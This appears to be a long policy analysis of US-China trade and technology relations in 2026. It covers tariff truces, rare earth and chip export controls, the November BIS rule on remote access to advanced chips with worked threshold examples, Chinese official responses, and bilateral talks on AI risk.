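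On May 20, MOFCOM confirmed the 200 aircraft and said the tariff cuts might cover at least $30 billion of goods on each side, according to Zhang (2026) in *China, US Make Progress on Tariffs, Agricultural Trade, Other Key Issues*. On rare earths, it promised only to review applications for compliant civilian uses, as it had since 2025. The White House had named yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium as metals in short supply. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called that list "curious" because China's April 2025 controls had never covered neodymium, according to S&P Global (2026).

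The American request about rare earth processing equipment closely resembles China's complaint about chipmaking equipment. American companies want Chinese machines and know-how so they can produce rare earths without depending on China, and Chinese chipmakers want foreign machines for a similar reason. Washington can defend its controls by citing the military uses of advanced chips, though rare earth magnets also have military uses.

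Only MOFCOM reported the promise to supply aircraft engines, which is the one item in either account that would limit American export restrictions. Such a guarantee would make it harder for BIS to cut off jet engine parts as it did in the spring of 2025, although MOFCOM did not say what form the guarantee takes.

Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, published in China Briefing, reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Jensen Huang was at the summit, and Nvidia was still waiting for Beijing to admit the H200. Bessent had made a similar denial in June 2025 and contradicted it a month later. Greer's denial is easier to believe because Washington had already approved the H200 for export. It would have been awkward for Chinese negotiators to ask for better chips while their own government was holding up the H200.

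### How a court ruling changed the tariff talks

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The ruling removed the two 10 percent tariffs that the United States had kept under the Busan truce, one over fentanyl and one that Washington called "reciprocal". The administration replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff. In March it opened two investigations under Section 301, a law that permits tariffs against unfair trade practices, and China responded with investigations of its own.

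Bessent said in May that he believed China would accept a return to the earlier rates "as long as they don't go higher". MOFCOM said it hoped US tariffs would stay within the level agreed in 2025, whatever the reason for them, and did not object in principle to a return to the earlier rates. Huld inferred that each investigation would produce a 10 percent tariff, restoring the old total.

China was thus willing to accept tariffs that an American court had struck down, in return for a ceiling on them. Neither published account includes a Chinese request for a similar ceiling on export controls. The ruling also made export controls more useful to Washington relative to tariffs, because a Section 301 tariff requires an investigation first, whereas BIS can issue an export control that takes effect the same day.

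### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Negotiators met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, just before Xi's visit. Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026) summarises MOFCOM's ten-point account. *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026), from the conservative American news site Human Events, quotes the White House's fact sheet, and ChinaTechNews's *US China trade deal* (2026) gives further details from it.

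| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | "Consensus on recommendations" for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods each way | Agreed cuts on about $30 billion each way |
| American goods covered | Farm goods, seafood, wood, cosmetics, medical devices | Farm goods, personal care products, medical devices, coal |
| Chinese goods covered | Small appliances, toys, holiday decorations, children's car seats | Toys, home appliances, baby products, kitchen and bathroom goods, holiday gifts |
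| Coal | China buys at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 | Lower tariffs will make imports easier in both years, no amount |
| Farm trade | A working group on barriers to market access | A working group on access in both directions |

As in May, the White House gave a quantity for Chinese purchases, while MOFCOM described only the conditions that would encourage them. So if China buys 6 million tonnes of coal in 2027, the White House could call that a broken promise, and MOFCOM could answer that it had promised a lower tariff and delivered it.

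MOFCOM's ten points include financial services and passenger flights but not rare earths, chips or any new limit on export controls. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also omits chips but includes Iran and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews reports that critical minerals were also on the agenda. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both within the trade consultations that Bessent and He Lifeng lead.

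The rare earth problem returned within six weeks. On November 6, Bessent and Greer told He that Beijing must immediately carry out its year-old commitments on critical minerals and farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

### The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment

In May, the White House described the Board of Trade as a body through which the two governments would "manage bilateral trade across non-sensitive goods". MOFCOM says the board's main task is to improve bilateral trade. By late September, the negotiators had agreed on the board's mandate, structure and procedures but had not published them, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026). MOFCOM and the US Trade Representative's office will jointly lead the board's working group on agriculture, which is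 due to meet before the end of 2026.

The tariff cuts are its first project. In June the US Trade Representative's office invited comments on which Chinese goods should get relief, and *A Rare Opportunity* (Allen, Galvez and colleagues, 2026) advised importers to gather evidence quickly. Under the September agreement, about 90 percent of the covered products on each side will return to the most-favoured-nation rate, the ordinary tariff a country charges most of its trading partners. If the United States charged an ordinary 4 percent on a toaster and an extra 20 percent because it came from China, the importer would then pay 4 percent instead of 24. Both governments will apply the cuts at the same time, once they have finished their domestic legal procedures.

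Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, later proposed expanding the arrangement from $30 billion to $300 billion, Seth reported in the South China Morning Post.

The Board of Investment has a looser remit. The White House called it a forum for discussing investment, and Xinhua's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) reports that MOFCOM expects regular talks on opportunities and barriers. Bessent, who was to chair it on the American side, said it would keep non-sensitive investments from being referred to CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China argued that this gives the Treasury more influence over which technologies count as sensitive. His example was batteries. Chinese companies lead in them, and a battery may go into a family car or an AI data centre.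 Officials would have to decide whether a Chinese company may license the materials technology, and whether it may also supply the electronics and software.

### Does the limit to non-sensitive goods exclude chips?

*The Missing Deliverable* (Evenett, 2026) reports that American officials described the goods they had in mind as "non-sensitive", "non-critical" and "non-strategic". AI chips fit none of these descriptions. Bessent's examples were fireworks and very cheap consumer goods, which the United States does not intend to make at home.

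The White House, however, did not define the term. Andrew Harding, a Heritage Foundation analyst who favours a hard line on China, notes that it never listed the sensitive sectors, and he expects Congress and companies to want a say in the list (Harding, 2026, in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*). MOFCOM's accounts of the tariff cuts do not mention the restriction. In May the ministry referred to products "of concern" to each side, and in September it said that market needs and industrial interests had guided the choice. Under that wording, China could ask the board to discuss chips.

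Asking the Board of Trade to take up chips would achieve little, even if the two governments dropped the word "non-sensitive". The board has so far dealt with tariffs and farm trade, and Combs notes that it is not a licensing mechanism. A Chinese company that wants an H200 needs an American export licence and Chinese permission to import it, and a lower Chinese tariff provides neither.

Export controls are discussed outside the board. Greer said the board handles matters not covered by the Busan terms, under which the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its rare earth controls of October 2025. Bessent and He lead the consultations that oversee both the board and the Busan terms. They can discuss toys and export controls in separate meetings, but a failure in one could easily affect the other. If China slowed its rare earth licences, for example, Washington could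 delay the tariff cuts even if rare earths were never on the board's agenda.

The limit therefore excludes export controls from the tariff bargain but not from the negotiations. But even the Busan terms include very little about AI chips, and there is no public evidence that either government offered to include them in a deal in 2026, although the H20 episode shows that American officials have been willing to do so.

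### The extension to January 10, 2027

The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. In May MOFCOM said that extending it was in both countries' interest, while Bessent said he was "not in a rush". In September the two governments extended it by only two months (The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026)). MOFCOM said this gave both sides time to assess how well the terms had been carried out, and hoped that high-level talks before the end of the year would lead to another extension. Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington that they intended to attend each other's APEC and G20 summits, which would give them more chances to meet.

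The affiliates rule remains suspended until January 10, 2027. BIS had scheduled it to return automatically on November 10, and negotiators could not cancel that return by themselves, but Zhang's report of MOFCOM's terms shows that the suspension was part of the arrangement the two governments extended. Unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies can therefore still buy goods that the rule would deny them. BIS has not withdrawn the rule, so these subsidiaries do not know whether they will still be able to buy those goods in February.

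China's matching suspensions expire on different dates:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese controls on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Due to start on January 11, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |

If the truce lapsed, the two rules with the widest reach beyond each country's borders would take effect at about the same time. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony would stay suspended for another 17 days, giving negotiators a little time to repair the damage before American buyers lost those metals too. China's October 2025 package also included controls on five more rare earths, which S&P Global listed in May as due on November 10, 2026. The extension should cover these controls because they are part of the suspended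 package.

A two-month extension keeps pressure on both governments but is of limited use to companies. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory that needs dysprosium, or a Chinese supplier planning next year's purchases of American equipment, needs to know what the rules will be well beyond those two months.

### The American complaint about distillation

On September 8, less than two weeks before the negotiators met in New York, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, such as its answers to a million questions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six.

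In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They were right that it is common, and it is not in itself illegal; developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and American officials object to Chinese companies doing this on a large scale. The Chinese defence does not address whose models the companies used or whether they had permission, which is what the American complaint is about.

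The dispute gave Washington a response to China's complaint that the United States withholds technology from companies willing to pay for it. The United States now accuses some of those companies of taking the technology anyway. Chip controls do little to prevent this because a company can query an American model over the internet without owning an advanced chip. Even the AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restriction on such use.

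The seriousness of the grievance depends on how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the chip controls have been less effective than their supporters hoped, because companies short of chips found another way to catch up. China could also call the advisory another overstretch of national security, since American companies could treat a breach of their terms as a commercial matter. The counterargument is that a model that can help with cyberattacks is a security concern regardless of how its developer trained it.

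The dispute remained unresolved after Xi's visit. Neither MOFCOM's ten points nor the Foreign Ministry's eight mention distillation.

### Why there was no lasting settlement

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the main purpose of the Beijing summit was to reaffirm the Busan promise not to escalate, above all through American chip controls and Chinese rare earth controls. In DigiChina's forum in May, he wrote that this did not appear to have happened. He added that a delay until September would probably mean that both Washington and Beijing had major internal disagreements about the terms of an extension.

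The matter did slip to September, and the governments then agreed to an extension of only two months, as one would expect if Triolo was right. Bessent's quarrel with the Commerce Department and the Chinese dispute over how many H200s to admit are independent evidence of divisions on both sides. But a government that agrees internally may also prefer a short extension. The American warning of November 6 suggests that Washington wanted rare earths delivered before it promised a longer one.

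Triolo also blames both sides' strategy. He argues that each has overused its control of supplies, and that "escalate to de-escalate" now harms companies and allies without producing stable leverage. He thinks some people in Washington want more pressure because they wrongly assume the United States can quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. The events of 2025 partly support him, since new controls on one side repeatedly brought new controls from the other. Pressure did win concessions in London and Busan, which weakens his claim about leverage, but those concessions were temporary and each side kept the ability to apply the same pressure again.

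Harding considers the lack of a settlement a success. He wrote in June that the United States had won sales of aircraft and farm goods without opening sensitive sectors, and that the harm from opening them would have outweighed the economic benefits. He thinks the rivalry is too deep for a "grand bargain". He also wants the administration to apply a presumption of denial to Chinese trade and investment proposals unless they pose no security risk or only risks it can fully mitigate.

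This explains why an American government might refuse to bargain over chips, but the Trump administration had already bargained over the H20. It also leaves American manufacturers dependent on Chinese licences. Harding wants Washington to hold China to its commitments, but the November warning shows that this is hard because MOFCOM has never confirmed the American version of them.

Triolo wants both governments to limit their use of controls, while Harding wants the US to keep its own whatever China offers. A lasting agreement would have to overcome both Harding's objection that chips strengthen a rival's military and Beijing's reluctance to depend on American chips. Neither man's explanation addresses that reluctance, which made access to the chips less valuable as a concession.

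Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, was more hopeful about the boards. She wrote in the DigiChina forum that regular negotiations could help avoid "surprise attacks", though they might not create trust. The boards do not require either government to give notice of a new export control. BIS issued its next major control, the remote-access rule, on November 16, six days after the original truce would have expired.

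## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad without the agency's permission. The rule also extends chip licensing to five more countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on November 19, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. China accused Washington of departing from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures. The meeting did not settle the dispute.

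### Why renting was legal before

Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a US licence to install an H100 in its own data centre in Malaysia. But it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian company and use it from Beijing over the internet, receiving the results of calculations but not the chip itself. BIS concluded in January 2009 that US export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

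The new rule controls the chips in the data centre rather than redefining renting as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before exporting an advanced chip, or passing it on to someone else, if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre serving companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies once the data centre provides these customers with a "significant volume" of computing power.

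The requirement can also apply to chips already in place. If a data centre bought H100s in 2024 to serve Malaysian banks, its owner or operator needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese AI developer. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the present owner had no part in the original sale or the chip is inside a foreign-made server.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It does serve the same purpose, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. But BIS had told companies for more than 17 years that they could sell remote access, so for them the restriction is new. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute.

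Renting gives Washington one advantage over a sale, because the data centre operator can cut off a customer, which is impossible once a chip has been sold and shipped to China. BIS seems to have taken some account of this, since it will review applications to serve Chinese tenants case by case but presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own the chips abroad.

### The threshold and a worked example

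A "significant volume" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It would take 760 H100s about 770 days to perform that many at their full rated 8-bit speed. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but hardly enough to train a leading model.

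A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor with 2,000 H100s might rent 400 to each of two Chinese AI developers and the remaining 1,200 to Malaysian banks. The banks' chips do not count towards the threshold. Each Chinese tenant has 400 × 15,832 = 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million, which is above it.

The operator needs a licence only if BIS adds the two tenants' computing power together. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". The total probably counts, because the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP and because Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The operator could avoid the problem by taking back 50 chips from one tenant, which would leave the two with a combined 11.9 million TPP.

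BIS also combines the totals for "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Johor company rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers there and 500 more at a linked site in Thailand, the combined total would be 15.8 million TPP. If the two sites operated separately, each would total 7.9 million and neither would need a licence.

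A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in all, and stay below the threshold at every site. It could run finished models on these chips, but training one large model would be harder because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites might turn them into linked data centres. The rule therefore restricts training models more than running them.

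Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that legally bought and rented out its chips may therefore have to drop a customer mid-contract. The threatened restrictions would cut off future supply, which matters a great deal to a company that has to buy new Nvidia chips every few years.

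BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence to choose videos for TikTok users, but would need a licence to train a chatbot on them. The exemption makes the rule more proportionate, but it is hard to police because the same chips can do both jobs and the operator may not know which one its customer is running.

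### Licences for five more countries

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who uses the data centre that receives them. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

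Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Johor can thus buy 2,000 more H100s without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in a fast-growing market. They are still subject to the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese tenants.

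BIS made it harder for chip factories to serve designers in countries where chip exports need a licence. BIS presumes that an advanced processor ordered by an unapproved designer is an AI chip for data centres, and the new rule leaves factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule is meant to stop a company in Singapore, for example, from ordering AI chips from TSMC by passing them off as ordinary processors.

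BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may add companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. If the US restricted imports of Malaysian furniture because of evasion at a data centre in Johor, for example, it would hurt Malaysian businesses with no connection to AI.

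The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia took positions on chip diversion in the week before the rule. Singapore confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country welcomed investment in data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". That position is closer to Washington's aim than to Beijing's, but the ministry did not say in the statement whether Malaysia accepts a US licence requirement for its own companies or a limit on renting to Chinese ones.

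Companies have until January 19, 2027, to send BIS comments. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, since both determine how much Chinese business an operator can keep.

### What BIS rescinded and what it kept

In May 2025, BIS promised to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Over the next 18 months, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Enforcing the old rule might have prevented some of that, since it would have required official review of large orders in Malaysia and Singapore.

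The rescission ends the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the country quotas. BIS also removed the control on the weights of closed AI models and most of the licence exceptions created in 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored the licence requirements that applied to certain groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS kept two parts. One is the exception for advanced compute manufacturing, which lets companies outside the embargoed countries ship chips to one another while they develop and make them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which BIS needs in order to control what happens to Taiwanese-made chips in a Malaysian data centre.

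| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions for allies and small orders | Embargoed countries, other groups covered before 2025, and five more countries |
| Country quotas | About 120 countries | None |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits in allied countries and a warning to American cloud providers | Licence above 12 million TPP, anywhere |
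| Weights of closed models | Licence for the largest models | No such control |
| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Time to comply | 120 days for most requirements | Immediate, with 90 days for existing rentals |

The new rule is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule for most countries. Poland and Portugal no longer have quotas, and a Polish university can buy H100s without US permission. BIS has dropped the country tiers that the Chinese Foreign Ministry attacked in 2025, although the five countries named in the new rule could reasonably feel that they are still in a lower tier.

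The new rule is stricter than the 2025 restrictions for Chinese companies that rent chips, because its threshold applies regardless of the model's size or whether the developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, so the 2025 restrictions would have barely reduced their access to rented chips in such countries. The new rule could reduce it a lot.

Small buyers in the five named countries are also worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. A company in Singapore that wanted 100 H100s could have used that rule's exemption for small orders, but now it needs a licence. The successor rule therefore requires fewer buyers to apply in most of the world, but more in Southeast Asia.

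BIS's reasons also changed. In 2025 it worried that model weights could be stolen from any country, friendly or not, but it has since abandoned the control based on that worry. What remains is almost entirely about China and the other embargoed countries, which makes the rule easier to justify to Poland but harder to present to Beijing as anything other than a measure against China.

### Megaspeed and the pressure on the Commerce Department

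Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024, according to a CNN report relayed by ChinaTechNews's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

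The Megaspeed affair concerns both smuggling chips into China, which was already illegal, and renting them to Chinese companies, which was not. The new licences for Singapore and Malaysia target smuggling, while the 12 million TPP threshold restricts renting. Proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips would support the licences but would not show that renting is dangerous.

Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump said on November 16 that he understood both sides, and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump's guess was right, the trade truce had protected Chinese access to chips for a time, though no published agreement required it.

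Congress was also pressing for action. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

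Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury's role is awkward for China, because Chinese trade negotiators who want the rule changed will have to raise it with Bessent, whose department helped write it.

Domestic pressure explains the rule's timing more convincingly than a wish for something to trade away in Shenzhen. Lawmakers had wanted such a rule for at least a year, and the Megaspeed affair made it harder for the Commerce Department to delay further. The timing does raise suspicion, because Trump often threatens or takes technology measures against Beijing before such meetings, according to Reuters, and the United States gave up newly imposed restrictions in London in 2025. Washington could still use the rule in later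 negotiations.

### The Chinese statements of November 17

Both ministries responded the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States had interfered with China's trade and its scientific and technological cooperation with other countries. MOFCOM made similar charges in a statement that appears in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

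| Charge | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstretching national security | Both ministries | Both ministries |
| Long-arm jurisdiction | MOFCOM | Foreign Ministry |
| Interference in other countries' trade with China | MOFCOM | Both ministries |
| Breach of multilateral trade rules | MOFCOM | MOFCOM refers to the "international economic and trade order" |
| Harm to innovation and to American companies | MOFCOM | Neither |
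| Dividing the world and holding back developing countries | Foreign Ministry | Neither |
| Departing from what the two sides had agreed | Neither | Both ministries |

The complaint about interference is much stronger than it was in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule threatened little lawful trade with China. BIS had treated a Malaysian company's rental of H100s to a Chinese developer as outside its rules, but it now requires permission for such rentals. The United States can answer that the company chose to use American technology, but the company made that choice when these rentals didn't need permission.

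The rule's text gives some support to Guo's charge of coercion, because BIS threatens whole countries with import restrictions, which goes beyond attaching conditions to American technology. A tariff or a ban on unrelated goods would be ordinary trade pressure to make other governments enforce a US rule. Washington has not yet acted on the threat, and Malaysia says it wants to prevent evasion in any case.

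The evidence on national security is more mixed. BIS cites the use of advanced models in weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and the exemption for recommender systems shows an effort to exclude harmless uses. But the threshold applies equally to a Chinese bank and a military contractor, at least until an official reviews the application.

The ministries dropped two of their broader arguments. Guo no longer spoke for the developing world, and MOFCOM no longer quoted American companies. Guo's omission is surprising because four of the five named countries are developing economies, and Brazil could make its own most-favoured-nation complaint, since BIS does not require the same licence for neighbouring Argentina.

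### The leaders' consensus and the threat of countermeasures

MOFCOM said that the rule departs from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". It could not make this objection to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, because there was no truce at the time. It first made a similar charge in May 2025, over the warning against Huawei's chips. The new charge has the same weakness, because no published text from Busan, Beijing or Washington contains an American promise not to add chip controls. The terms on export controls concern the affiliates rule, which remains suspended.

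MOFCOM can argue that the rule goes against the purpose of the truce. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the Busan agreement as a pause in an escalating battle of export controls, and a new worldwide licence requirement is hard to reconcile with a pause. The objection would be weaker if BIS had only closed a loophole in its existing rules, as it maintains. But the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 undermine that claim, because they show that renting was permitted rather than an evasion of the law.

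Guo promised the usual necessary steps, but MOFCOM made China's threat conditional, saying that China would take "countermeasures" if the United States were to "insist on going its own way". The ministry did not name a measure or set a deadline. The condition gave Washington room to make a concession before the truce expired and let Beijing receive Trump two days later without having retaliated first.

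The threat was credible because China had already retaliated during the truce. On August 5, 2026, it announced countermeasures to American restrictions on Chinese companies, as China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports. It tightened export controls on drones and their key components, began a national security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on its countermeasure list. The two governments still extended the truce the following month.

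### Shenzhen and the G20 in Miami

Xi met Trump at the airport on November 18, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader. Their talks the next day lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump said that the Board of Trade had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" and that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. MOFCOM announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon.

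EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit, which included a meeting with Vladimir Putin, produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions tariff cuts of roughly $60 billion, which match the $30 billion in each direction that the governments had agreed in September. The leaders discussed guardrails for AI, but Washington did not withdraw or soften the remote-access rule.

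George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that doing so could build trust. It could also help Trump in farm states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two earlier summits of 2026 had followed the same pattern.

Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve immediately "should be managed constructively". In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi was restrained because officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the Trump administration for the new controls, and so want to preserve his relationship with Trump himself. The quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick fits that reading. But Trump let the rule be issued as he left for Asia, and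 relying on him works only if he is willing to overrule the Treasury and face a Congress that wants stricter controls.

Beijing could have retaliated in late November by letting its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. Instead, it briefly extended the suspension, which kept the ban available as a later countermeasure.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Garcia Herrero thinks Xi's officials need to "negotiate night and day" before then with the parts of Trump's team that are friendly to China. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS told Ganglani that the main question was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January 10, and that the talks might continue up to that date. He also said the focus had moved from tariffs to export controls on both sides.

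Negotiators could agree to ease the rule without repealing it. BIS could raise the threshold after the comment period, take a country off the list, or approve most applications under case-by-case review. Existing data centres have until February 17 to get licences, more than five weeks after the truce is due to expire. Chinese companies may therefore not know how much rented computing power they will keep until after the governments have decided whether to extend the truce.

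## US-China government talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Three days after BIS issued the remote-access rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety. Their governments had held their first official meeting on AI risk in May 2024, let the talks lapse for more than two years, and resumed them in September 2026 as part of the trade consultations. China complained about American technology restrictions before and during the first meeting. There is no public evidence that it suspended the talks over chips or demanded looser controls as a condition of attending.

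### The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

On October 17, 2023, BIS tightened its chip rules to close the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. The next day, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles meant for all countries. In the text published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", as well as forming "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The text does not mention chips or the United States.

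Global Times reported the initiative together with the new US rule, which MOFCOM wanted Washington to drop immediately. China is very unlikely to have drafted the principles overnight in response to that rule, but the October 2022 controls had already given it a reason to include this language.

China's charge of monopoly seems to have been a complaint that Washington used the dominance of American companies to keep their products from Chinese buyers. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, but it wanted to sell to China. In 2025, China did something similar to Washington's controls with its own dominance of rare earths.

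The rest of the initiative contains proposals that many American officials could accept, such as testing AI systems according to their level of risk and regulating the riskier ones more strictly. But China also said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and wanted AI technologies made public on open-source terms. China had combined safety and access to technology in one position before the two governments met to discuss either.

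### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation.

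Each government published its own account of the discussion. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called it "candid and constructive" and described open communication about AI risk as part of managing competition responsibly. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and emphasised carrying out what the two presidents had agreed.

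The accounts differed more over complaints, as each government publicised its own and left out the other's. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in the field of AI, and that it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology.

China had new reasons to complain. The October 2023 rule was in force, and a week before the meeting the Commerce Department had revoked some licences to sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50 percent. China still sent its delegation and said afterwards that it wanted the talks to continue. It protested against the restrictions at the meeting but did not make their removal a condition for talking about risk.

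The Geneva meeting ended without a joint commitment or a date for another round. But each government co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Fudan University reports that observers took it as a sign that the AI talks could extend to military strategy.

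The statement covers only the final decision. It would not stop either country from using AI to analyse radar data, identify targets or recommend a response. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. The leaders also set out no way to check compliance. But they agreed on a specific limit and published it, which their governments had not managed in Geneva.

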